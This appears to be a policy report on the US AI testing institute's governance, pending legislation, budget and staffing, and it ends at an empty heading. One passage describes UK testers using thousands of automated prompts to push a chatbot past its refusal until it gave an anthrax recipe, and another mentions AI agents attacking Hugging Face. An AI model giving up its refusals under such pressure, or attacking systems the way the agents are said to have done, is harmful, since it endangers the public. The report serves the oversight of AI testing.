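The White House was involved with the institute well before the informal reporting line that came to light in November. Around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage the institute with him, according to CNA. That month the administration pushed out the institute's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. In June, Cairncross was among the officials who told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments. The plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House followed in October.

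The evidence for the November arrangement comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press (AP). Besides the worry about muted findings, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, told the AP that the hope had been for nonpartisan experts to make policy in the public's interest.

The defenders, who hope for more influence, can cite UK AISI, which appears to have more influence across government than the American institute, although neither has regulatory powers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

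An informal reporting line leaves no record, so if a finding disappears, Congress can't tell whether the scientists changed their minds or an official told them to drop it. Informal managers can also change priorities without announcing a decision. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios told a House committee in July that the institute could use more resources for testing. On another occasion he told lawmakers that AI standards were "the focus that they should have," according to MeriTalk. He may want both testing and standards work, but the office is too small to do much of both.

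President Trump has also set up a body above the agencies, the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* says the group should produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities, and on the government's role in managing them, within 120 days, which is the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

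The Force coordinates policy and does no testing, but its duties overlap with the institute's job as industry's primary contact. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* quotes Trump's announcement, which lists coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies among those duties. None of the Force's four leaders comes from Commerce.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a national-security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence weakens the point a little, since his commission is the main federal consumer-protection agency. The White House says the Force will secure American leadership for the benefit of the public. A more practical defense is that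 Cairncross, the Treasury and the Commerce Department spent the summer competing for control of model testing, and a group with the president's authority could settle such disputes. That would strengthen testing only if the Force asks for the institute's results, and there is no public sign yet that it has.

### What a statute would and would not change

If Congress established the institute by law, a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it or drop its duties at will. Transformer argues that this stability might help it attract staff. The law could also protect the secrets that companies share and give the director a place in White House discussions.

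Writing the institute into law would not by itself fund it, require any company to hand over a model, or require any official to act on test results. A president who disliked the institute could also leave its top post empty.

Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill closest to passing, would keep the institute in NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text prepared for the committee vote, would require the commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months. The director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That role is the best provision in the bill, because it would give the institute access to the White House without giving the White House control over it.

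Several other provisions are weaker than they first appear:

- The director "may" publish evaluations, and would follow NIST's review procedures for publications where practicable.
- The secretary "may" study a move out of NIST. Transformer describes the bill as calling for such a study, but the text leaves it optional, and it covers only homes inside Commerce.
- No government, federal or state, could use information that a company supplies to regulate the related activity.
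- The center would have no regulatory or enforcement power, and the whole section would expire after five years.

The limit on regulation should make companies more candid, but it could also stop an agency from acting on a danger that a company had revealed to the testers. A court would have to decide how broadly the limit applied.

If this bill had been law at the start of 2026, the administration could still have removed Burns, because the bill does not protect directors from dismissal. Officials could still have pressed his successor to stop publishing, because publication is optional. But the bill would have set the commerce secretary a deadline for appointing the first director and given the institute the right to attend the meetings on Anthropic's models.

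Two amendments would fix much of this with little added burden. Congress could require the institute to publish at least a summary of each evaluation of a released model, with exceptions for classified material and trade secrets. It could also require officials outside the institute to submit any request to change or withhold a finding in writing, and let the oversight committees see those requests.

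### The bills and where they stand

In 2024 Obernolte sponsored a House bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law, and a similar bill advanced in the Senate, but neither was enacted. Baksh (2025) reports in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* that Obernolte promised to try again after Trump revoked the Biden order.

Other lawmakers preferred the Energy Department. In 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act, which would have given the department a program to evaluate the security risks of AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a compulsory evaluation program for advanced AI in the same department. Neither bill has become law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in particular treats advanced AI more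 like a hazardous technology than a commercial product, which makes Energy a more natural choice than Commerce.

Obernolte's current bill has advanced the furthest. Its last recorded step was the science committee's unanimous approval on 25 June 2026, a week after he introduced it. Roll Call reported that he withdrew amendments to raise the funding level and to lift a limit on expert hires, and that the chairman, Brian Babin, promised to keep working on the funding.

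Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a much larger plan in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. It would establish the institute directly under the commerce secretary, outside NIST, for three years. The institute would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check whether large developers follow their own safety plans and whether those plans are good enough. It would write rules on the auditors' qualifications and conflicts of interest, read their reports, and refer violations to the attorney general. It could charge fees to the auditors and the developers.

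This would fill a gap in the White House accord, which left nobody to decide who is fit to audit. But it would also turn the institute into something close to a regulator. A company might share less in voluntary tests if the testers work alongside the people who license its auditor. The draft also contains the same ban on using companies' information to regulate them, which fits awkwardly with a duty to refer audit findings for enforcement. Industry critics attacked what they called an "aggressive auditing regime," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Most Democrats objected instead to the limits on state AI laws, and by July Transformer judged that their opposition had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

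The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, keeps the auditing plan. It would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the commerce secretary, responsible for licensing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a developer's size. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to keep a licensed verifier permanently. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could temporarily suspend the model, subject to court review. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

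For government testing, one advantage of the FRONTIER Act over the June draft is that it separates licensing from testing, so the institute could stay in NIST and keep its voluntary relationship with developers. But the act's summary does not mention the institute or any testing staff for the under secretary. A commerce secretary considering a suspension would need technical advice from someone other than the verifier the developer is paying, and Congress should probably require the institute to provide it.

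LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

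### Who checks the NSA?

None of these bills would settle the NSA's role in deciding which models count as covered frontier models. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the June order lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. If the benchmark is badly designed, the NSA could miss a dangerous model or burden an ordinary one, and the developer could not examine the benchmark to find out why.

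The White House order itself is a little less one-sided. The Treasury and CISA share the work of building the benchmark and setting the threshold, in consultation with other officials, and the NSA director then makes the determination. IAPS, a think tank, takes "determination" to mean only the decision about each model, though the wording could also cover the threshold. The difference may not matter much in practice, because CISA has lost many of its staff and the Treasury does not specialize in hacking, so the NSA's view will probably prevail at both stages.

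FAS wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. Liu names four candidates: MITRE's national security center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The centers would do the assessments, but federal agencies would still make the decisions. This arrangement follows FedRAMP, the program in which independent assessors examine cloud computing services before agencies authorize them. FAS also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive early access to covered models, because the order contains none.

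Officials will probably object that another assessor would slow a process that has only 30 days, and that every additional person who knows the benchmark makes a leak more likely. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable, because the centers already work under Defense Department contracts. That answers only part of the objection, since a contract doesn't guarantee that the right specialists will be free in the week a model arrives.

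A cheaper version would avoid most of the delay. The centers could examine the benchmark itself once or twice a year and recheck a sample of past decisions, instead of acting as an intermediary between the developer and the NSA each time. A small team with security clearances could do this, which would also limit the risk of leaks.

Independence is a harder problem for the proposal. The centers would be independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which sponsors them and contains the NSA. The Commerce Department would be a better sponsor for this job. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* separately proposes a new research center there, which could compete with industry for staff more easily than a government office can. It would take longer to set up than a contract with MITRE. Neither version would let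 the public see much, which is the main complaint in Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order*. The assessors would have to write an unclassified summary to address that.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, is the other available check. It belongs to the legislative branch, so neither the commerce secretary nor the Pentagon can dictate its findings. The order gives GAO no role. The FRONTIER Act would require it to report every year on the market for private verifiers and their independence from the AI industry, but not on the government's own testers.

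Committees can ask the GAO for a review without passing a law. The GAO could examine whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company, or whether officials have altered the institute's findings, and issue a public report with a classified annex. Such reviews often take a year or more and their recommendations aren't binding, so they can't correct a mistaken decision about a model due out next month, though they can make officials more careful in later decisions.

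### The new Congress

The bills all expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again under Democratic majorities. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put those majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. The Senate majority is short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and both majorities are far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Any law on the institute will therefore need Republican votes and, in practice, Trump's signature.

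Oversight requires neither. From January, Democratic chairs can subpoena records, call the institute's managers to testify about the reporting line, and request GAO reviews. They might do so immediately, because members of Congress were already asking in August why the institute had stopped publishing its reports.

Obernolte's bill to put the institute into law is the easiest to pass, because the science committee's Democrats voted for it and their senior member, Zoe Lofgren, supported giving the institute more money. The FRONTIER Act's chances are less certain. Trahan is rewriting it, and Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. It would please more Democrats but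 could lose the Republican support she needs.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA. His proposed SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead in testing and verifying AI models, so the senator with the most influence over the NSA could be one who wants a civilian agency in charge. House Democrats also have to decide which committee handles AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had not ruled out a special panel as of October, and some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

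## Costing the institute and finding the money

A temporary law funds most of the federal government until 11 December 2026. The law that replaces it will set the US institute's budget for the following weeks or months, before the bills to reorganize government testing have to start again in January. The institute now gets about $10 million a year. The White House has requested $27 million, and the most detailed outside estimate of the cost of the institute's assigned work is $84 million.

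### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Congress gave the institute $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. FedScoop reported that the institute had received the same amount in each of the previous two years, although the number of developers with testing agreements rose from two to five over that time.

Even the $10 million is not guaranteed. The statement that accompanied the 2026 law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, reserves "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work but only "up to" $10 million for the institute.

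Transformer's figure of $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so $5 million a year is a fair approximation. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a transfer of $4.3 million in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund. This was probably the first part of the loan. Both $15 million and the lower figure, which excludes the loan, were right for 2026. Only the lower figure applies to 2027, unless some of the loan is left over.

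The institute or NIST will probably have to repay at least part of the loan. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), the Technology Modernization Fund began in February 2024 to require agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and since May 2025 it has preferred full repayment. If the earlier rule applied here, the debt is at least $5 million, or half of one year's appropriation. A second loan looks unlikely, because House and Senate appropriators both propose only $5 million in new money for the entire fund in 2027.

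### How much more Britain spends

American sources put UK AISI's budget at six, eight or ten times the US institute's. Transformer says "almost six times" and puts the US budget at $15 million, which implies a British budget of nearly $90 million. The Associated Press puts the US budget at $10 million, one-eighth of the British one, which implies about $80 million. The two roughly agree on the British budget and differ mainly over whether to count the American loan in the US one. Neither states the British budget, so both British figures are inferred from rounded ratios.

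The factor of ten comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 proposal for a much larger institute. It lists UK AISI's initial funding as £100 million (about $125 million), but that was start-up money, not an annual budget. With the loan finished, the best estimate for late 2026 is a factor of eight or nine.

Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US institute. If it has nearly six times the funding, it has up to twice as much to spend per employee, which leaves more for computing and outside research.

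The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. That looks too high. Federal spending is roughly four times total British government spending, so the equivalent of UK AISI's $80–90 million would be nearer $350 million. IFP may have used a larger figure for UK AISI or a narrower measure of the British budget.

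### Where the 2027 money stands

The administration's request for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October, would add $16 million to what NIST counts as an existing base of $11 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the new total as $28 million, apparently because it credits the institute with a $0.9 million adjustment that the formal submission applies to all of NIST's AI work. The usual figure of $27 million is more likely to be right.

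The House Appropriations Committee sent its bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), to the full House on 15 May. It would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the White House requested and about $118 million less than in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and has no separate line for the institute. The institute's share may depend on an accompanying statement, as it did in 2026.

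Neither bill is close to becoming law. As of mid-November, the Senate committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when members would meet to debate the Senate bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Congress had passed none of the regular 2027 spending bills by the start of the fiscal year, and the current stopgap keeps spending largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). That keeps the institute's funding at about $10 million.

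Another temporary spending law now seems likely. Defense Daily published *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* alongside news that the two parties had still not agreed on total spending and that the White House had sent Congress a list of exceptions for the next temporary law, which would let chosen programs spend more than they did the year before. Defense Daily mentions exceptions for munitions, a battleship and missile defense, though a military publication might not mention civilian requests. An exception for the institute would cost about $17 million over a full year and would be the quickest way for Congress to fund the increase.

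Lawmakers have proposed two authorization levels for the institute. An authorization permits spending but does not provide the money. Obernolte's bill to put the institute into law would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, Roll Call reported. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million.

The lower figure came from a procedural rule. House appropriators limit how much new bills may authorize for an agency, and Transformer reports that the limit for the institute is $20 million. Obernolte thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. He had proposed that amount in an amendment, but withdrew it in June because nobody could yet know exactly what the institute would need.

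His bill would therefore authorize $7 million less than the president has requested. Congress could still provide $27 million, since it has funded the institute for three years without an authorizing law. But House rules let members object to spending above an authorized level, and opponents of an increase could cite a figure that the institute's supporters had voted for. If Obernolte reintroduces the bill in January, he should first ask the appropriators to raise the authorized level.

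### What another $16 million would buy

NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million on research and published evaluations. It plans 34 new posts, including five for AI research scientists, five for evaluation scientists, four for research engineers or scientists, and two for specialists in offensive hacking. None of the job titles is specific to biology or chemistry, although NIST lists chemical and biological threats among its reasons for the request. Two general "physical scientist" posts may cover those fields.

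Salaries and benefits would cost only $5.1 million in the first year, partly because NIST expects to lose a quarter of the new posts' working time to vacancies while it recruits. The next largest items are about $3 million for research contracts, $2.1 million for services from private suppliers, $1.9 million for communications and utilities, and $1.8 million for equipment.

NIST measures the benefit of the increase by the number of reports it publishes on frontier models. It expects to publish eight in 2027 and twelve in 2029 with the increase, compared with four and five without it. In 2027 the government would pay $16 million for four additional reports, or $4 million each, though this overstates the cost per report because the same staff would also run tests that stay confidential. A more serious problem is that NIST set this target in April, before the June halt to the institute's model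 reports. If the halt continues, the institute could spend the whole increase and still fail the only performance measure attached to it.

The increase also comes with cuts to the rest of NIST. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), prepared for a July hearing, shows NIST's total budget falling from $1,847 million to $854 million. Two-thirds of that drop comes from one-time projects ordered by Congress coming to an end, but most permanent programs would shrink too. Biotechnology would lose about a third of its funding, which could leave the institute with fewer NIST biologists to consult.

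### The $84 million estimate

In 2026, after the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, IFP published cost estimates for two versions of the institute, a "limited" one at $26 million a year and an "equipped" one at $84 million. IFP estimated the staff needed for each duty that the AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave the institute, then compared the results with UK AISI and other testing bodies.

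The equipped version has four areas of work:

- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government, through direct hiring, hackathons and joint research
- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to run the evaluations and monitor AI progress at home and abroad
- $10.2 million to distribute findings, work with industry and represent the country in international standards bodies

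Building tests is the most expensive part because each needs a realistic task and a reliable way to score it. IFP expects much of this cost to come early, since a finished test can run for years while its builders move on to other work. That may be optimistic for frontier models, which can improve so quickly that a test soon becomes too easy.

The four areas add up to $52 million. To reach $84 million, IFP adds the cost of managers and support staff, then 10 percent of personnel costs for overhead. It then adds 10 percent of the combined sum for contracts and grants, and 8 percent for computing. The breakdown below works backward from the total and assumes that the four areas contain only personnel costs. Only the first and last amounts come from IFP.

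| Item | Cost (millions) | People at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Four areas of work | $52.0 | about 149 |
| Managers and support staff | $12.7 | about 36 |
| Overhead | $6.5 | |
| Contracts and grants | $7.1 | |
| Computing | $5.7 | |
| Total | $84.0 | about 185 |

These figures imply about four technical employees for each support employee, but IFP says it used between six and ten. With IFP's stated ratios, the total would be $74 million to $79 million. IFP may count managers and briefing staff separately from support staff, which would explain some of the gap. It offers a spreadsheet with its full method, and anyone drawing up a budget should use it to resolve the discrepancy before asking Congress for the extra $5 million to $10 million.

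The $350,000 per person is also a simplification. It combines a salary near the top of the ordinary federal scale with benefits and running costs, and IFP applies it to everyone from receptionists to senior researchers. IFP acknowledges that the figure is too high for administrators and too low for the best technical staff. Some costs may also be counted twice, because IFP derived the running costs from NIST's spending on internal operations and then added 10 percent for overhead.

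Even so, IFP's estimate is close to NIST's own plans. IFP's equipped institute would cost about $454,000 per employee, including contracts and computing, while NIST's requested increase comes to about $472,000 per new post. Since the two groups reached similar averages from different starting points, the number of employees affects the total cost more than the disputed percentages do.

The computing estimate is the weakest part of IFP's cost model. IFP sets it as a share of personnel costs, but the computing a test needs depends on the AI model and the task. An agent that works for days on a simulated network can use far more than a model answering a list of questions, and a proper test repeats the run many times. If developers provide free access to their models, $5.7 million may be plenty. It would not pay for a secure data center where the institute could run copies of the models itself,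 and IFP doesn't list one.

### A larger plan with a secure facility

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposal, "CAISI+," includes such a facility, which would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments because some tests require the tester to hold a model's weights. CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff.

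FAS proposed four stages:

1. In the first six months, the institute would borrow classified computers from Energy Department laboratories, start procurement for its own facility, and find initial money by moving existing funds or through a supplementary appropriation.
2. By the end of the first year, it would have special hiring powers, formal agreements with other agencies, and a direct line to the National Security Council.
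3. Between 12 and 18 months, it would begin construction, recruit most of the technical staff and start work on evaluations, emergency assessments and safety research.
4. After 18 months, it would reach full capacity, including the ability to warn the president directly about an urgent AI threat.

FAS wanted full capacity by early 2027. That date is now weeks away, and the institute has neither the facility nor the money for the first stage. The schedule was always tight, because construction was to start after a year and full capacity was due only six months later.

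The gap between the two plans' headline figures comes mostly from the one-time cost of the facility. IFP's $84 million falls within the FAS range for annual costs. IFP priced the duties that the administration had already assigned, including a good deal of standards work and international representation, while FAS added a crisis role and a research program on how to control advanced AI. FAS's wide ranges reflect uncertainty about how large the facility should be and how much of the work the Energy Department could take on.

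In its plan, FAS expects 15 to 20 percent of employees to work in support, including lawyers, buyers and IT staff. IFP's $84 million total implies just under 20 percent, so it may be a better guide to actual needs than the support ratio IFP quotes.

Here is roughly what each level would pay for:

| Annual budget | Source of the figure | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Present appropriation | A small team with some tests for the main dangers; about four public reports a year, if officials allow them |
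| $20 million | Ceiling in Obernolte's bill | The present work done somewhat better, with little room for new duties |
| $26 million to $27 million | IFP's limited institute; White House request | Core tests of new American and foreign models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers; basic standards; about 60 people |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped institute | All the assigned duties, with more frequent and thorough testing, work with intelligence agencies and help with incident response; about 185 people |
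| $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million once | CAISI+ | A secure facility for holding model weights, emergency assessments for the president, and research on controlling advanced AI |

The biggest practical difference is between the third and fourth rows. At $27 million, the institute could run its core tests on important models, but if two major releases came in the same week, it would have to choose between them. It would also have few people free to read long records of what agents did, which is the slow part of a modern evaluation. At $84 million, it could cover several releases at once and keep a separate group building the next tests.

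### Six sources of money

Direct appropriation should pay for the permanent staff, because it is public and Congress can renew it every year. But it exposes the institute to punishment for unwelcome results. A president can request less the following year, and a lawmaker whose district includes a developer can press for a cut. Congress could reduce this risk by writing a minimum funding level into the law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) does this for another part of the Commerce Department, reserving at least $16.4 million for enforcing trade duties against China. It also lets several Commerce offices spend some of their money over two years, which would help an institute that can't predict when developers will release models.

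NIST could move its own money without waiting for Congress to pass a budget. IFP puts NIST's main research account at about $1.1 billion and estimates that managers have considerable discretion over 70 percent of it. The usable sum is smaller, because in 2026 the account included $405 million for projects that Congress had chosen. Gates and Szakal put the laboratories' share at $844 million, and 70 percent of that is about $590 million. Finding $17 million would take a manageable 3 percent of this flexible money. Raising the institute's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take an eighth of it, while the laboratories already face a cut of about $115 million.

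Moving money from other NIST programs to the institute currently poses an unusual conflict of interest, because Arvind Raman runs both NIST and the institute. Laboratory managers who lost funds could reasonably question whether he had acted for NIST or for the institute. The best first source of money is NIST's other AI work, which receives about $45 million a year and partly overlaps with the institute's.

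The Commerce Department also has a Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which IFP says typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments. The fund could pay for servers or a secure room, but it is poorly suited to salaries because the institute could hire people one year and be unable to pay them the next. Relying on it would also make the institute more dependent on the commerce secretary, who could withhold money if the institute's findings embarrassed a favored company.

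Other agencies could pay the institute for tests under the Economy Act, which lets one part of the government buy services from another. The General Services Administration is an obvious customer, given its existing agreement with the institute. The Senate's draft bill goes further for a different Commerce office, which it would require to charge agencies for managing their use of radio frequencies. But paying customers might start to set the institute's program. If the Pentagon provided most of the money, the institute would probably do more hacking tests and publish fewer of them. Agencies can also lend staff, but IFP regards all these arrangements as stopgaps that couldn't sustain even the limited institute.

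A NIST Foundation would be a nonprofit that could accept money from companies and philanthropists on NIST's behalf. Congress would have to create it through the EPIC Act, which has been introduced in two successive Congresses but has not passed. Donors could act faster than appropriators and support things that government budgets handle badly, such as fellowships. But the most likely donors are AI companies, whose models the institute tests, and philanthropists with strong views on AI, whom this administration distrusts. The foundation should therefore take no part in evaluations and should publish every gift. IFP agrees that the core work would still need appropriations.

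Company fees could raise the most. Federal agencies normally have to send money they receive to the Treasury, but Congress can make exceptions, and the Senate draft lets the International Trade Administration keep $12 million in fees. If the five developers with testing agreements split the full $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. For a company at the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion spending threshold, the fee would be about half of one percent of its annual development spending.

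A fee for each test would be a mistake while testing is voluntary. Companies could avoid the fee by not submitting a model, and the institute would lose income whenever it annoyed a customer. A levy would work better if Congress imposed it on every large developer, whether or not it submitted models, and sent the money to the Treasury for Congress to appropriate. The institute would then gain nothing by pleasing a particular company. But developers would probably resist the levy, and some might share less with the institute in response. The levy makes more sense as part of a law that also requires testing than as a short-term way to fund the 2027 budget.

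### Building up in stages

The institute can't be fully built in a year, even with more money. NIST assumes 34 new posts in its request, and at that pace the institute would need almost five years to reach 185 people. If it received $84 million immediately, much of the money would probably go unspent or into contracts that a small staff couldn't supervise.

A more realistic budget would be $27 million in fiscal 2027, about $50 million in 2028 and $84 million in 2029. At IFP's average costs, that would pay for roughly 60, 110 and 185 employees. The later hiring would still be fast for a government office, so Congress should make the money available for two years and ask how many posts the institute has filled before approving each increase.

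The first stage can start before a full-year budget passes. NIST could move $17 million from elsewhere in its research account, or Congress could add an exception to the next stopgap funding bill. The first hires should be people who build tests, since everyone who joins later will depend on their work. Contractors could help with specialized tasks, and Energy Department laboratories could lend secure computers.

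The second stage depends on the president's budget for fiscal 2028, which the White House would normally send to Congress in February. In Gates and Szakal's schedule from June, NIST's proposal goes through the Commerce Department and then the White House budget office, so officials are probably settling the figure now. IFP considers the budget request the administration's most powerful way to influence future funding and wants it to include the full $84 million. A request for $50 million, with a published plan to reach $84 million the following year, would be easier to defend because the institute could show that it was able to spend the money.

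The secure facility needs a separate decision, made earlier than its place in the budget suggests. Because construction is slow, the institute should pay for a design and a survey of existing government sites in the first stage, at a small fraction of the FAS set-up cost. Congress could then withhold the $155 million or more until it knows whether the Energy Department's laboratories would suffice.

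## Hiring and keeping technical staff

A bigger budget will produce more tests only if the US institute can hire people to build and run them, and none of its six teams is hiring. Low pay probably explains less of government's trouble recruiting AI specialists than people assume, because UK AISI has built a team more than three times as large as the US institute's with almost exactly the same top salary.

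### The skills a testing team needs

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four UK AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused at first, but after the experts used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Getting that answer took programming, but judging whether the recipe would work takes a microbiologist, and interpreting one success in thousands of attempts takes a statistician.

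The Federation of American Scientists proposes the following mix for its larger version of the institute. The third column shows this mix for an office of 100.

| Function | Share of staff | In an office of 100 | Typical jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 40–60% | 45 | Research engineers, AI scientists, statisticians |
| Security operations | 25–35% | 28 | Hackers, biologists, chemists, security managers |
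| Policy and strategy | 10–15% | 11 | Leadership, risk assessment, work with other agencies |
| Support | 15–20% | 16 | Lawyers, buyers, computing administrators |

The midpoints of the ranges add up to 110 percent, so an office can't use all of them. The Federation doesn't divide the groups by specialty. A reasonable guess for the 45 researchers would be 30 engineers, ten AI scientists and five statisticians. The 28 people in security operations might include 12 hackers, ten biologists and chemists, and six people to protect the institute's systems and the unreleased models it works with.

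The institute could manage with fewer biologists and chemists if other agencies lent theirs. IFP expects the Energy and Homeland Security Departments to help develop tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Hackers may be harder to borrow, since the NSA now has its own classified benchmark to run. The two offensive-hacking specialists in NIST's 2027 request look too few for an office whose mandate lists cybersecurity as the first risk.

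Plans like these tend to leave out the people who organize research. The UK AI Security Institute advertised for one in August 2026, under the title *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The job is to turn a vague question into a project with milestones, deal with obstacles, and recommend stopping work that isn't producing results. In a small team, senior researchers end up doing this.

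### How many people there are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. According to the institute's *About* page in June, it had more than 100 technical staff, plus separate policy, operations and strategy teams, and funding of £66 million a year (about $88 million). The May figure may include only technical staff.

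No equally direct figure exists for the US institute, and NIST describes its teams only as small. Transformer's July ratio of more than three to one implies about 30 US staff if the British total was 100, and perhaps 50 if it was 150. The budget implies a similar number. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, $10 million pays for 29 people, and the $15 million available in fiscal 2026 would have paid for 43. The best estimate for mid-2026 is therefore about 30 to 40 people. The number may be lower now, because the institute has lost people and isn't recruiting.

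If the institute had 30 people in the proportions shown in the table, it would have three or four hackers and three biologists or chemists, so one resignation could remove a third of its knowledge of a subject.

### What the government can pay

The top ordinary federal salary in IFP's model is $195,200, the highest step of the highest grade on the general pay scale in 2025. IFP thinks the institute needs to pay its scientists and engineers at that grade or above, and its senior researchers and team leaders more than that grade allows.

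Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000). This consists of a base salary of £74,605 at ordinary civil-service rates and a technical allowance of £70,395. The lowest technical level pays £65,000 to £75,000, including an allowance. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97 percent of the base salary only.

Companies pay far more than governments do, but many of UK AISI's staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars for what some call a "tour of duty," according to The Star. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads its red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The US government could have hired him at a similar salary without changing its citizenship rule.

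Suppose the US institute employed 100 specialists at $195,200 each and raised their pay by 50 percent. Each would earn $292,800, and the raises would cost about $9.8 million a year, before higher pension and payroll costs. That is nearly the institute's entire current budget, but only about 12 percent of IFP's $84 million. The new salary would still be far below a multimillion-dollar offer. The raise would mostly help the institute compete for people who might otherwise choose a university, a nonprofit or an ordinary software company.

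The raise would also face legal limits. Senior scientific posts could pay at most $225,700 in 2025, and most other federal employees could not receive more than $250,600 a year, even with bonuses. Paying $292,800 would probably require a new law or special approval from the highest level of government.

A smaller raise is possible now. Moving 20 senior people from $195,200 to $225,700 would cost about $610,000 a year in salary, if NIST could get approval for that many senior posts. NIST should give the first raises to the leaders of the cyber and biology teams, who are the hardest to replace.

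### Ways around the limits

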